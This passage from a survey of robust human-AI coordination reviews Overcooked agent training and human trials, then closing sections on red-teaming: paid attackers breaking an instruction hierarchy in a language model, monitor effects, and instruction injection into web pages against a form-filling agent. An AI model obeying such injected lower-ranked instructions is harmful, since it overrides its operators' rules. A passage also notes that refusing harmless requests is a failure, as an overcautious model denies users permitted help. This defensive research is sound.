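The same growth appears in other work on sequential decisions. In *Ask to Learn* (2026), the errors come from a learned model of the environment instead of a partner, and one part of the total grows with roughly the square of the number of timesteps. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses a version for discounted returns, in which the difference between the states that two policies visit can be up to γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between their actions. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 99. Tighter proofs cannot always remove this growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without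 further assumptions, no imitation algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the game's length, even if it can ask the expert what to do along the way. The worst cases are tasks in which the agent cannot recover from a single mistake.

One could reply that most tasks aren't like that, since a cook who drops an onion can pick up another. Suppose a single different action, after which the partner goes back to normal, never lowers the score by more than *c* points. The total loss is then at most εT*c*. With ε = 0.01, the partner takes about four different actions in a game, and if each loses the equivalent of 10 timesteps, the total loss is at most 40 of the game's 400 timesteps.

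*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) gives a small example of this kind of tolerance. An AI adviser plans 600 steps of assistance to a simulated person, using a model with an error in one of its inputs. Moderate errors did little harm, but the test covered only one version of a simple model, and the errors were in the planner's assumptions, not in the person's actions.

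Recovering from mistakes helps less when the mistakes are habitual. A cook who always makes the wrong move in one situation is at a distance of 1 from a careful cook there, so an ε of 0.01 doesn't apply. If the situation arises 20 times and each mistake loses the equivalent of 10 timesteps, the total loss can reach 200 timesteps, or half the game. A mistake may also be hard to undo because of how the agent responds. In a narrow kitchen, for example, one unexpected turn can leave each cook waiting for the other to move.

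### People who react to the agent

People react to the agents they play with, and a constraint set can allow for this by including, for example, a cook who steps aside whenever the agent approaches. It is harder to allow for people whose habits change as they gain experience with the agent, because the set was built before they had that experience.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. A self-driving car's designer needs to predict how pedestrians will behave to choose the car's policy, but changing the policy can change their behavior. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses past data to draw a range around each prediction that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. Its usual guarantee can fail when the data come from pedestrians responding to a different policy.

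Similarly, suppose designers train a kitchen agent to expect little help, so it ignores onions that people leave for it on the counter. People who play with it may soon stop leaving them. New recordings would then appear to confirm that people don't help, and an agent trained on those recordings would be just as cautious.

An accurate model of a person can also go out of date as the person learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models a person who receives advice from an algorithm and gradually learns how much each piece of information matters. If the algorithm starts with a correct estimate of the person's beliefs, that estimate later becomes incorrect.

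One way to handle people's adaptation is to keep updating the agent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* alternates between revising the policy and accounting for how people's behaviour changes in response, using a form of conformal prediction that tolerates such changes. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* likewise notes that its error estimate is pessimistic, because a real algorithm would probably learn too. People's adaptation can also help the agent, as it did when Carroll and colleagues' players learned to keep out of the agent's way. But if the agent's success depends on people adapting, its score with a partner who can't adapt is weak evidence of its score with people. Continual updating also requires people to play with versions of the agent that are still unsuitable for them.

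### What the score leaves out

All the guarantees so far concern the training reward, which in Overcooked is points for soup. A person may also want to cook with tomatoes, to have something useful to do, or to avoid being pushed around. An agent can be very robust as measured by score if it makes the soup alone and leaves its partner with nothing to do.

Researchers can partly answer this objection in controlled experiments by telling people to score as high as they can. Yu and colleagues did this only in the second half of their human study. In the first half, people played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were. Yu and colleagues treat such feedback as the fundamental measure, because a person with unusual preferences may choose a lower-scoring plan, and the score then doesn't fully reflect how well the agent helped.

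Their agent nevertheless trains to maximize the game score, even with partners who have hidden rewards. It learns to help a partner who likes tomatoes because tomato soup adds to the score. If a partner wanted to line up clean plates on the counter, which adds nothing to the score, the agent would have no reason to help. A designer could include the partner's own reward in the agent's objective, but the agent would then have to infer that reward from a few minutes of play and distinguish a harmless preference from an attacker's wish for the task to fail.

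### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A constraint set can be too wide, so that the agent guards against things nobody does, or too narrow, so that people do things the agent never trained for. Researchers often look for a generalisation gap by comparing the agent's return in training to its return when paired with people, but this comparison can be misleading.

The joint-or-solo game, where a successful joint plan earns 10 and working alone earns 4, shows how. In the table, training allows one rate of sabotage and real people ruin the joint plan at another:

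| Sabotage allowed in training | Sabotage by people | Plan the agent learns | Worst return in training | Return with people | Best possible return with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | Joint | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 10% | Solo | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 10% | 70% | Joint | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Training with 50% sabotage makes the set too wide, but this does no harm, and the agent does better with people than it did in training. With 70%, the agent gives up 5 points, but its return is the same in training and with people because the solo plan doesn't depend on a partner. A designer who checked only for a drop between the two would miss the loss.

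If a less cautious agent does better with the same people, that suggests training against a wide set of sabotaging partners hurt the more cautious agent's performance. Recordings of the games may help explain why. For instance, the agent might keep fetching its own plates while its partner stands ready with one, even though the blockades it trained for never occur.

If the set of training partners is too narrow, the agent's return with people falls below its lowest return in training. Its failures should also cluster in situations where people do things that the training partners almost never did. A low return alone doesn't show that the set is too narrow, because some partners are impossible to work with. Another agent must also do well with the same person.

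Yu and colleagues' tests with scripted partners meet that last condition. An agent trained by fictitious co-play had practised only with cooks who made onion soup, although the kitchen also accepted tomato soup. It scored 15.6 points with a scripted cook who kept putting tomatoes into the pot. The agent trained with hidden rewards scored 277.9 with the same cook, so the first agent's low score came from the choice of training partners, not from the scripted cook.

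Testing with a human proxy may not reveal that a set is too narrow, because the proxy can be narrow in the same way. Yu and colleagues compared games played by people with games played by the human models from Carroll and colleagues, and found that the models covered only a small part of what people did.

Wu and colleagues' experiments let both kinds of mismatch be compared in one game, though with programs in place of people. The agent controlled three hunters chasing a prey, and the prey's policy was fixed. The first two rows below use the widest and the narrowest possible assumptions about the prey:

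| What the agent trained against | Return against the real prey |
| --- | --- |
| Any behaviour by the prey (self-play) | 29.7 |
| One model that imitates ten recorded games | 21.3 |
| The worst model that fits those games (Constrained Self-Play) | 34.6 |
| The real prey | 34.3 |

Here the narrow assumption did more harm than the wide one. The shortfall from the wide assumption may be partly due to chance, since the returns varied between runs. Wu and colleagues also compared win rates in training and testing in Google Football, a simulated football game. Agents that relied on a single imitation model won less often against the real opponents than in training. Agents from Constrained Self-Play won more often on average than in training, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the training opponents being stronger than the real ones.

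The set of partners an agent trains against can also be too wide and too narrow at once. It might include a cook who blocks the plates, even though the agent never meets one, and leave out a cook who prefers tomatoes, even though the agent meets one every day. Averaging the results over many people could then hide the agent's failures behind its unexpected successes, so a designer has to look at the results person by person.

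## Results with cooperative human partners

Trials with people are the only direct way to check whether an agent's training partners were similar enough to the partners it will meet. In most of these trials the people try to help, and several recent trials tested agents that had never trained with an adversary. If these agents do as well with people as adversarially trained agents do, a designer who doesn't expect attacks has little reason to use adversarial training.

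### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues compared three ways of training an agent. The first was self-play. In the second, a population of agents practised with one another, and copies of the best regularly replaced the worst. In the third, the agent started in self-play and gradually switched to practising with a model trained on recorded human play.

When paired with a human proxy, both agents trained without human data scored far lower than they did with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match a program that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

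Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens, and in the other two it did about as well as the better of its rivals. The overall difference between agents was statistically significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), as was this agent's lead over self-play (p = 0.01) and the population method (p < 0.01).

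These p-values may be too small because the test seems to treat one person's games in different kitchens as independent. The 224 is roughly the number of independent observations the test assumes, but only 60 people took part.

The lead was also smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapted to the awkward agents. It depended on the quality of the human model too. In *Forced Coordination* and *Counter Circuit*, where the model imitated people poorly, the agent trained with it had no clear lead. A planning program was even more sensitive to the model's quality. It did well with an exact model of the proxy but got stuck in loops with a model trained on different recordings.

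Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposes the agent to more situations, which might help even if the model were nothing like a person. They thought this unlikely, because population training should also have made the agent more robust, yet population-trained agents failed in similar ways. They still suggested testing the idea by training a single agent in many different kitchens and checking whether self-play then works better with people. Recent studies have tried both varied kitchens and new kinds of varied partners.

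### Partners with something to avoid

In state-blocked coordination, the training partners try to deliver soup while avoiding particular situations, and they gain nothing by making the agent fail. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* to produce partners who play competently but in unusual ways. For example, a cook who avoids one part of a corridor has to carry onions the long way round.

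A blocked state is a full description of the game at one moment, including where both cooks stand and what they hold. In the simplest version, the partner's reward is

game reward − α × (1 if the next state is blocked, otherwise 0),

where α sets the size of the penalty. In practice, Kang and colleagues use a smoother penalty, which grows as the game gets closer to a blocked state:

α × sum over blocked states of 1 / (distance to the blocked state + ε),

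where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks one or more states from earlier games and blocks them. In four of the five kitchens, it blocks one at a time.
2. The partner's policy receives the blocked states as an input. It plays with a copy of itself and learns to score well despite the penalty.
3. The agent plays the ordinary game, half the time with its own copy and half the time with the partner. It pays no penalty and doesn't know which states are blocked.
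4. The agent learns to raise the ordinary score.

The partner resembles the hidden-reward partners that Yu and colleagues used, except that its only hidden preference is against certain states. The blocked states are an input to the policy, so one policy can play many different partners. Kang and colleagues also borrowed two features from E3T. The agent predicts its partner's next action, and the partner sometimes acts at random.

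Some states are essential to the task. A cook who refuses to pick up a plate is no more useful than one who can't reach the dispenser. The program therefore estimates how much each block costs:

value gap = expected return without the block − expected return with it.

It then picks a state with probability proportional to

exp(−β × value gap),

and raises β from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose that blocking one state costs 3 points and blocking another costs nothing. At first the program picks each half the time, but by the end it picks the costly one only about 5% of the time.

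Reddi and colleagues used a similar formula to make their adversary gradually more harmful. Here the sign is reversed, so the partners become less harmful as training goes on.

Kang and colleagues tested the parts of the method by pairing agents from separate training runs. The full method averaged 278.6 points across the five kitchens. When the program picked states uniformly instead of using the schedule, the average fell to 239.4. When they removed the blocked partners, it fell to 126.4. So most of the benefit came from the blocked partners, though the schedule mattered more in *Forced Coordination*, where the score was 160 with it and 115 without it.

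Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five kitchens. The players didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied between players. The agent trained with blocked partners scored highest in every kitchen, both with people and with a human proxy. With people, it averaged 2.9 soups per game, compared with 2.6 for E3T and 1.2 for self-play.

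E3T is the most informative comparison because the new method includes E3T's two main features. The new method scored about 12% higher than E3T with people, but more than twice as high in tests between separately trained agents. Some of the lead may come from tuning, since Kang and colleagues chose the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen.

The agent also had the fewest collisions (attempted moves that the other cook blocks) per delivered soup. But an agent that delivers more soup gets a lower ratio even if it collides just as often, so this isn't independent evidence of smoother teamwork. With six collisions in a game, for example, an agent that delivers 2.9 soups has about two collisions per soup, and one that delivers 1.2 has five. The players' ratings are better evidence. On a seven-point scale, they rated this agent highest for coordinating well with them.

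### Learning in many kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partner and the kitchen. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), builds on cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which trains a single agent by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens. CECP has two stages:

1. Six partners learn separately by self-play in generated kitchens, where the positions of the onions, pots and serving areas vary. The program saves early, middle and late versions of each partner, which gives a range of skill.
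2. The agent practises with these partners in generated kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

Zhang and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of training, so the agent had to deal with an unfamiliar partner and an unfamiliar kitchen at once.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people through Prolific and assigned each to either *Counter Circuit* or *Coordination Ring*. Each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, in random order. The agents were CECP, CEC, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP had a significantly higher average return than each of the others. Players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The researchers chart the returns but give no numerical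 effect size.

All the rivals except CEC had trained in the same kitchen where people played with them. An agent new to that kitchen still did better, so familiarity with the layout can't explain the result.

Greater variety among the training partners also doesn't seem to explain why CECP's agent did best with people, since its partners were the least varied in two kitchens, *Counter Circuit* and *Coordination Ring*. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each population acted in the same situations, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all of them act alike. In *Counter Circuit*, the figure was 0.334 for CECP's partners, 0.366 for MEP's, 0.377 for those of fictitious co-play and 0.493 for CoMeDi's.

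That leaves the variety of kitchens and the prediction task as likely causes. CECP beat CEC, which also had the variety of kitchens, but the two methods differ in both the partners and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task lowered CECP's score with separately trained agents. Nobody tested that version with people, so it isn't clear how much of the human result depends on prediction.

The agent did pick up some information about the people it played with, since it predicted their movements more accurately than chance. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer from the agent's internal state whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version. When they applied the classifier to the human games, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked.

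### Steering a team towards what has worked

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that meeting varied partners isn't enough. An agent may learn a safe style that works tolerably with everyone and never help a team find a better one. Their method, influence-based team steering, rewards the agent for moving the game towards patterns that have worked well before:

1. The program trains five teams. Each player earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to take a useful next step within four timesteps, and another for acting differently from the average team.
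2. A neural network learns to look at the last 20 timesteps of play and estimate which of the five teams they resemble.
3. The agent practises with members of those teams. It earns a bonus when the game comes to resemble a higher-scoring team more closely than it did ten timesteps earlier.
4. The program combines the agents trained for the different positions into one policy.

To calculate the bonus in step 3, the program gives each team a quality score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores, weighted by how much the game resembles each team. Suppose there are two teams, with qualities of 1 and 0.4. If the game resembles them equally, its quality is 0.7. If the probability that it resembles the better team later rises to 90%, its quality rises to 0.94, and the agent earns half the increase, or 0.12 points. Declines aren't penalized, so an agent could collect bonuses by repeatedly spoiling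 and repairing the game, but these bonuses are tiny compared with the 20 points for a soup.

The human trial had 30 participants. Ten each played with one agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. All of them played in *Forced Coordination*, *Asymmetric Advantages* and *Pipeline*, a kitchen where onions must go through a chain of steps before reaching a pot. The trial compared the new agent with agents trained by MEP and by GAMMA. Each game lasted 400 timesteps and advanced only when everyone had chosen a move, so the agent had no advantage in speed.

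The new agent had a statistically significant lead in two of the six settings:

| Setting | Influence-based steering | MEP | GAMMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pipeline*, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| *Forced Coordination*, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The leads over MEP are about 16% and 10%. A complete soup is worth 34 points, including small rewards for adding onions and collecting the soup, so the lead over MEP in *Pipeline* is about one extra soup per game.

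The lead over GAMMA in *Pipeline* was the most consistent. Its p-value of 0.0039, after correction for two comparisons, is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with ten people, which means that all ten scored higher with the new agent. Sheng and Paleja corrected for the two comparisons within each setting but not for all twelve in the trial. A simple correction for all twelve would leave only the *Pipeline* result against GAMMA significant.

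The MEP agent may also have been weaker than usual. MEP normally favours the hardest training partners, but Sheng and Paleja chose partners uniformly to keep the comparison focused on steering. If they also did this for the MEP agent, the trial did not test the part of MEP that most resembles adversarial training.

### Does simulation predict the human order?

Developers choose between agents mostly by testing them with software, so it matters whether those tests put agents in the same order as people do. Kang and colleagues published enough figures to compare six methods. The first column below averages the scores of separately trained agents from the same method over the five kitchens, and the second gives the average number of soups in a one-minute game with a person:

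| Method | Score between separately trained agents | Soups per game with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-blocked coordination | 278.6 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 223.8 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126.4 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 107.6 | 2.1 |

The same method is first in both columns, but the rest of the order is almost reversed. Among the other methods, nine pairs differ in the human column, and the simulated order matches the human order for only two of them. Scores on *Asymmetric Advantages* are so high that they have a large effect on the simulated averages. Without that layout, the orders match for four of the nine pairs, which is still no better than guessing.

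One reason for the mismatch may be that each method's agents played with partners trained by the same method. A high score can therefore reflect a good partner as well as a good agent. A human proxy gives every agent the same partner, which should make the comparison fairer. In the trials by Carroll and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, the agent that did best with the proxy also did best with people overall. But results with the proxy didn't always predict smaller differences. For example, GOAT's lead over two rivals in *Counter Circuit* disappeared when the agents played with people.

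Picking the winner is also an easier test than it sounds. In the three recent trials, the winner was the researchers' own new method, which they are unlikely to have tested with people if it had done badly in simulation. Papers where the new method fails with people may also be less likely to be published. A proxy would be more useful if it could rank the established methods, but the published figures give little reason to think that simulated tests can.

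Language models can also stand in for people. Sheng and Paleja gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the rules of the game and one of three personalities: agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The model chose one move per timestep. Averaged over all three personalities and all six settings, influence-based steering scored 186.9 with these partners, GAMMA 158.6, MEP 133.7 and fictitious co-play 110.6.

The language model also picked the eventual winner, but it put GAMMA ahead of MEP, while people did better with MEP in both settings where Sheng and Paleja report the human scores. It greatly overestimated the lead in two-player *Pipeline* as well:

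| Partner in two-player *Pipeline* | Lead of influence-based steering over MEP |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated partners like those in training | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 106.8% |
| People | 15.9% |

The close match between people and ordinary simulated partners may be luck, since it comes from one kitchen and ten people. Still, nothing here suggests that a language model with a personality is a better stand-in for a person than the older kind of simulation. Sheng and Paleja designed these partners to vary style in a controlled way, not to reproduce human play. They also collected personality questionnaires from the human players so that later work can check whether the simulated personalities resemble real ones.

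Many claims about working with people still rest on tests with software partners. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train an agent to learn skills that stay consistent across similar partners. Their abstract bases its claim of robust collaboration with people on results with a varied set of simulated partners and with human proxies. That is a reasonable first test, but it can't show whether the method would rank the same against competing methods in a human trial.

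### What a few minutes in a kitchen can show

These trials are all small, and people spent little time with each agent. Kang and colleagues' players had one minute with an agent in each kitchen, and Zhang and colleagues' players had a single game of 200 timesteps, half the usual length. Such short trials can't show what would happen if people worked with the same agent for weeks. They would learn its habits, which could narrow the differences between agents, or they could tire of an agent that seemed acceptable at first.

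The players were also volunteers or paid recruits who had every reason to cooperate. Sheng and Paleja's players were all between 20 and 35 years old. Zhang and colleagues' players ranged from 19 to 72, though half were under 29.

A more basic doubt is how much coordination Overcooked requires. Kang and colleagues' results for ordinary self-play agents give a rough measure of it, since they show how much two cooks lose when they haven't trained together:

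| Kitchen | Score with own copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Forced Coordination* | 200 | 10 |
| *Coordination Ring* | 287 | 41 |
| *Counter Circuit* | 158 | 32 |
| *Cramped Room* | 253 | 187 |
| *Asymmetric Advantages* | 500 | 499 |

In *Asymmetric Advantages*, strangers lose practically no points by being paired together, so the kitchen mostly tests how well each cook works alone. A person can make soup without help in several other kitchens too. While cleaning their recordings, Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone in *Cramped Room* could score about 220 points, or eleven soups, in 1,200 timesteps. So an agent that only stayed out of the way would still get a respectable score with a competent player.

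Even a large loss when agents play with unfamiliar partners doesn't prove that a kitchen requires much understanding of a partner. As Carroll and colleagues suggest, two self-play agents may fail together because each has reached a situation it never met in training. If so, an agent could do well just by having seen more situations, without working out what its partner intends. Zhang and colleagues recommend newer versions of the game that hide part of the kitchen, so an agent must infer more about its partner.

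None of the three recent trials included an adversarially trained agent, so they can't show whether training with varied partners produces agents that work better with people than training with adversaries does. GAMMA is an unreliable basis for comparing the methods indirectly, because its performance evidently depends on the kitchen, the implementation or both. Chaudhary and colleagues found it to be the strongest earlier method in a kitchen where GOAT beat it by 38%, but it did worse than MEP with people in the trials of Kang and colleagues and of Sheng and Paleja. Kang and colleagues' agent delivered about twice as many soups as GAMMA with people, but this doesn't show that it would do better than GOAT.

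These trials also don't show how strong an adversary should be. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only one version of GOAT with people, and none of the other trials compared adversaries of different strengths. The nearest evidence is from Kang and colleagues, who varied the penalty their partners receive near blocked states, but only in tests with software. In *Counter Circuit*, a penalty of 0.1 worked better than 0, 0.05 or 0.5. They chose 0.05 for *Coordination Ring* and 0.5 for *Forced Coordination*. If the best adversary strength varies as much between kitchens, a human trial would need to test several strengths in several kitchens, which would take far more games than any of these studies collected.

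## Results with people who attack

Cooperative players have no reason to look for gaps in an agent's training, but attackers do. Suppose a partner can do 100 different things in a kitchen and the agent copes with 99 of them. If a cooperative cook does one thing per game, and each equally often, the agent succeeds in about 99% of games. An attacker who tries a different thing each game finds the weakness within 100 games and can then use it every time, so the agent's success rate falls to zero from then on.

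Attackers also gain by behaving unlike any partner in the constraint set. If designers trained an agent against cooks who block the plate dispenser, an attacker can cover the counters with onions instead.

Except for one expert who attacked He and colleagues' robot, the human attackers in the main studies targeted robot grippers, text classifiers and language models. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about partners in a shared task.

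### Snatching objects from a robot

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, asked whether a robot could learn from people who try to make it fail. A simulated robot arm picked up an object, and a person at a keyboard then tried to pull the object out of its grip. The person could pull in six directions, always with the same force. The robot's reward was 0 if it failed to pick up the object, 1 if it kept hold of it, and 1 − α if the person pulled it away, where α is the penalty for losing the object.

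The researchers told 25 participants to make the robot fail as often as possible, but not that it was learning from them. Each participant practised with ten pulls and then attacked for about ten minutes, with one of five objects. For comparison, the researchers trained one robot with no adversary and another with a simulated adversary that learned which pulls worked. They then tested every robot on 50 grasps, each followed by a random pull. Averaged over the five objects, the results were:

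| Training | Successful grasps | Object still held after a random pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human adversary | 67.2% | 47.2% |
| Simulated adversary | 59.2% | 46.8% |
| No adversary | 47.2% | 26.4% |

Training against either kind of adversary also improved the robot's grip when nothing disturbed it, since a robot that gives up weak grips has to look for better ones. The difference between human and simulated adversaries was not statistically significant, and it is hard to judge because the published results contain only one run per object with the simulated adversary.

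Duan and colleagues had expected people to do better than the simulated adversary because people understand how objects behave. This understanding helped with a stick, which slipped out only when someone pulled along its length. Robots trained with people kept hold of the stick in 67% of test grasps, against 54% for the robot trained with the simulated adversary. But it gave no advantage with a bottle, which almost any pull dislodged. Some participants also stopped attacking properly. One avoided the pulls that the robot had trouble resisting, apparently to help it.

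The keyboard interface probably matters too, because it in effect gave the people a constraint set as well. They could attack in only six directions and at one strength, so a program can soon try everything that a person can. Someone standing next to a real robot could twist the object or push the arm. Duan and colleagues caution that the interface constrained what people did and that people may attack differently in the real world.

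One of the researchers also attacked a robot during training, when it had to handle all five objects in random positions. That robot kept hold in 34% of the tests, compared with 22% for a robot trained with the simulated adversary. An attacker who knows the system well may be a better training partner than a newcomer, but this result comes from one person and one robot. In all these tests, a program applied random pulls, so the study doesn't show how well any of the robots would keep hold if another person attacked them.

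### Imitating human attacks

Recruiting human attackers is expensive, so a designer might train a model to imitate them. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) did this for a program that reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. People had already written thousands of passages over three rounds to fool such programs. After each round, researchers trained a stronger program for people to attack.

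Sinha and colleagues used the 16,946 first-round attacks to train a text generator. They then trained a classifier on the human attacks and the generated ones together, and tested it on attacks from the later rounds. One version of the generator simply imitated the examples. Another also steered each new passage towards the intended answer. The researchers compared both with a widely used method that swaps important words for similar ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the last column giving results on a standard test set that nobody wrote as an attack:

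| Added to the human attacks in training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 82 |
| Simple imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 74 |
| Steered imitation | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 75 |
| Word swaps | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 13 |

Training on imitations of human attacks helped against attacks that people wrote later, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary examples. The classifier scored 90% on ordinary examples before any training on attacks, 82% after training on human attacks, and about 75% once the imitations were added. It was still weak against the later rounds, given that guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time.

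An adversary that does a lot of damage can still be a bad training partner. The word swaps fooled existing classifiers more often than any other attacks in the study, but training on them ruined the classifier. Similarity to human attacks was not a reliable guide for choosing training attacks either. By a standard measure of text similarity, the word swaps were closer to the second-round attacks than the simple imitations were.

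Sinha and colleagues then gave the simple generator fewer human attacks to learn from and had it produce 10,000 new ones each time. With 1,024 human attacks, the classifier scored 36.5% on the second round and 36.1% on the third, better than with no generated attacks. With 500, it did better on the third round but worse on the second. They found that the gains did not generalise below 500. With 100, the scores were 27.8% and 28.9%, both worse than with no generated attacks.

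The generator needed only about 1,000 human attacks, but the classifier had already trained on all 16,946 before the researchers added the generated ones. The result therefore doesn't show that a designer needs only about 1,000 human attacks in total.

In a second task, detecting hate speech, the benefit for later rounds was much smaller. With steered imitation, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.80 in one later round and from 0.77 to 0.79 in the next, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both gains are about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

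Nobody attacked the retrained classifiers directly. The people behind the later attacks were trying to fool other programs, so they could not target any weaknesses that the new training had left or created. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

### Paying people to break a language model

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, then let people attack the finished system. The hierarchy ranks instructions by source, with the company that provides the model first, then the developer of the application, the user, and finally material the model retrieves, such as web pages. An attack succeeds if a lower-ranked message makes the model break a higher-ranked instruction.

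Training worked as follows:

1. Each task had a higher-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and an empty space for a lower-ranked message.
2. An attacker, itself a language model without safety guardrails, drafted a message for that space. It could test a limited number of drafts on the agent and revise them.
3. The agent answered the final message several times, and a short program checked whether each answer obeyed the higher-ranked instruction.
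4. The agent learned from the results. The attacker's own policy stayed fixed, but its attacks became harder because it was testing drafts on an improving agent.

An attacker could make the agent fail by making an easy task very difficult, like the adversary that walls off a maze. Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks that would stay simple no matter what the attacker wrote.

The agent could also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness would have risen from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests would have dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a separate helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%. Such a model would resemble the agent that always works alone in the joint-or-solo game, which is also safer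 with attackers but less useful to everyone else.

For the human test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people across the United States as red-teamers to attack the models and find their weaknesses. They could revise their attacks after seeing the results. Those who succeeded against a given model and type of task split a bounty, usually $510, which encouraged them to persist with hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

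| Model | Average attempts per task | Share of tasks in which the person succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini before training | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini after training | 52.4 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor that checks its answers | 43.1 | 7.1% |

This is good evidence that training against an artificial attacker can protect against people. People's success rate fell by two thirds, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. However, they attacked the same types of task as the artificial attacker and could write only in the same space, so the test covers only attacks that people can devise within those constraints.

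The 11.7% is also the rate for one person on one task. Guo and colleagues usually assigned 17 people to each combination of model and task type. If all the tasks were equally hard and people succeeded independently, at least one of the 17 would beat the trained model 88% of the time, or 71% of the time with the monitor. The true figures are probably lower because successes tend to cluster in the easier tasks. Still, when attackers can share what they find, the average attacker's success rate understates the risk.

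Guo and colleagues also froze the trained model and trained a new attacker against it. The new attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose throughout training, though more slowly when the monitor was in place. On a fixed set of attacks hidden in retrieved material, the trained model scored 100%, up from 44%. A perfect score on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who searches for new weaknesses.

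The training made the model slightly worse when no one was attacking it. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed. But in ordinary conversations, the share of answers preferred to those of an older model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### The same budget in stronger hands

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that fills in forms on web pages. Once per episode, an adversary could inject an instruction into a page at a moment it chose. The instruction had to look like something the page's author could have written. The episodes ran in a simulated web, where one language model predicted each new page and another judged whether the agent had completed its task.

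The agent first practised on ordinary tasks, chosen so that it succeeded about half the time. It then trained in alternation with the adversary for three rounds. The researchers saved the adversary from each round and tested the agent on 150 new tasks against these three and against Kimi-K3, a more powerful language model that had played no part in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

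| Agent | No attack | Adversaries from training | Kimi-K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| After ordinary practice | 79.33 | 54.34 | Not tested |
| After adversarial training | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |

With the same intervention budget, Kimi-K3 did almost twice as much damage to the original agent as the learned adversaries did. It also used more of the budget, attempting an injection in at least 95% of episodes, compared with 67% to 81% for the learned adversaries. A cap on the number of interventions therefore gives little protection if the real attacker is more skilful than the one in training. The calls to Kimi-K3 and the judge in this test cost less than $40 in total.

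Training added 7.72 points against Kimi-K3 and 6.44 points without an attack, so the gap between the two conditions narrowed only from 51.89 to 50.61 points. Every version tested against Kimi-K3 lost at least 47.66 points. The Kimi-K3 results come from only two test runs per agent, and those runs differed by several points.

It isn't clear how much of the 7.72 points came from training against an adversary. Ordinary practice alone raised completion against the learned adversaries by 6.27 points, two thirds of the total gain against them, before the agent had encountered any injections. In another comparison, an agent that skipped the practice stage finished only 0.44 points lower, so practice wasn't necessary for most of that gain. Testing the practice-only version against Kimi-K3 would have helped separate the two effects.

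Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, because an injection in the simulation could remove a button that the task required, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether tasks remained possible. During training, the adversary earned reward only when an injection turned a successful run into a failure. This reward is like regret measured against the agent's own return without an attack, so the adversary could still earn it by making a task impossible. Measuring regret against the return of a best response to the attack would remove that incentive.

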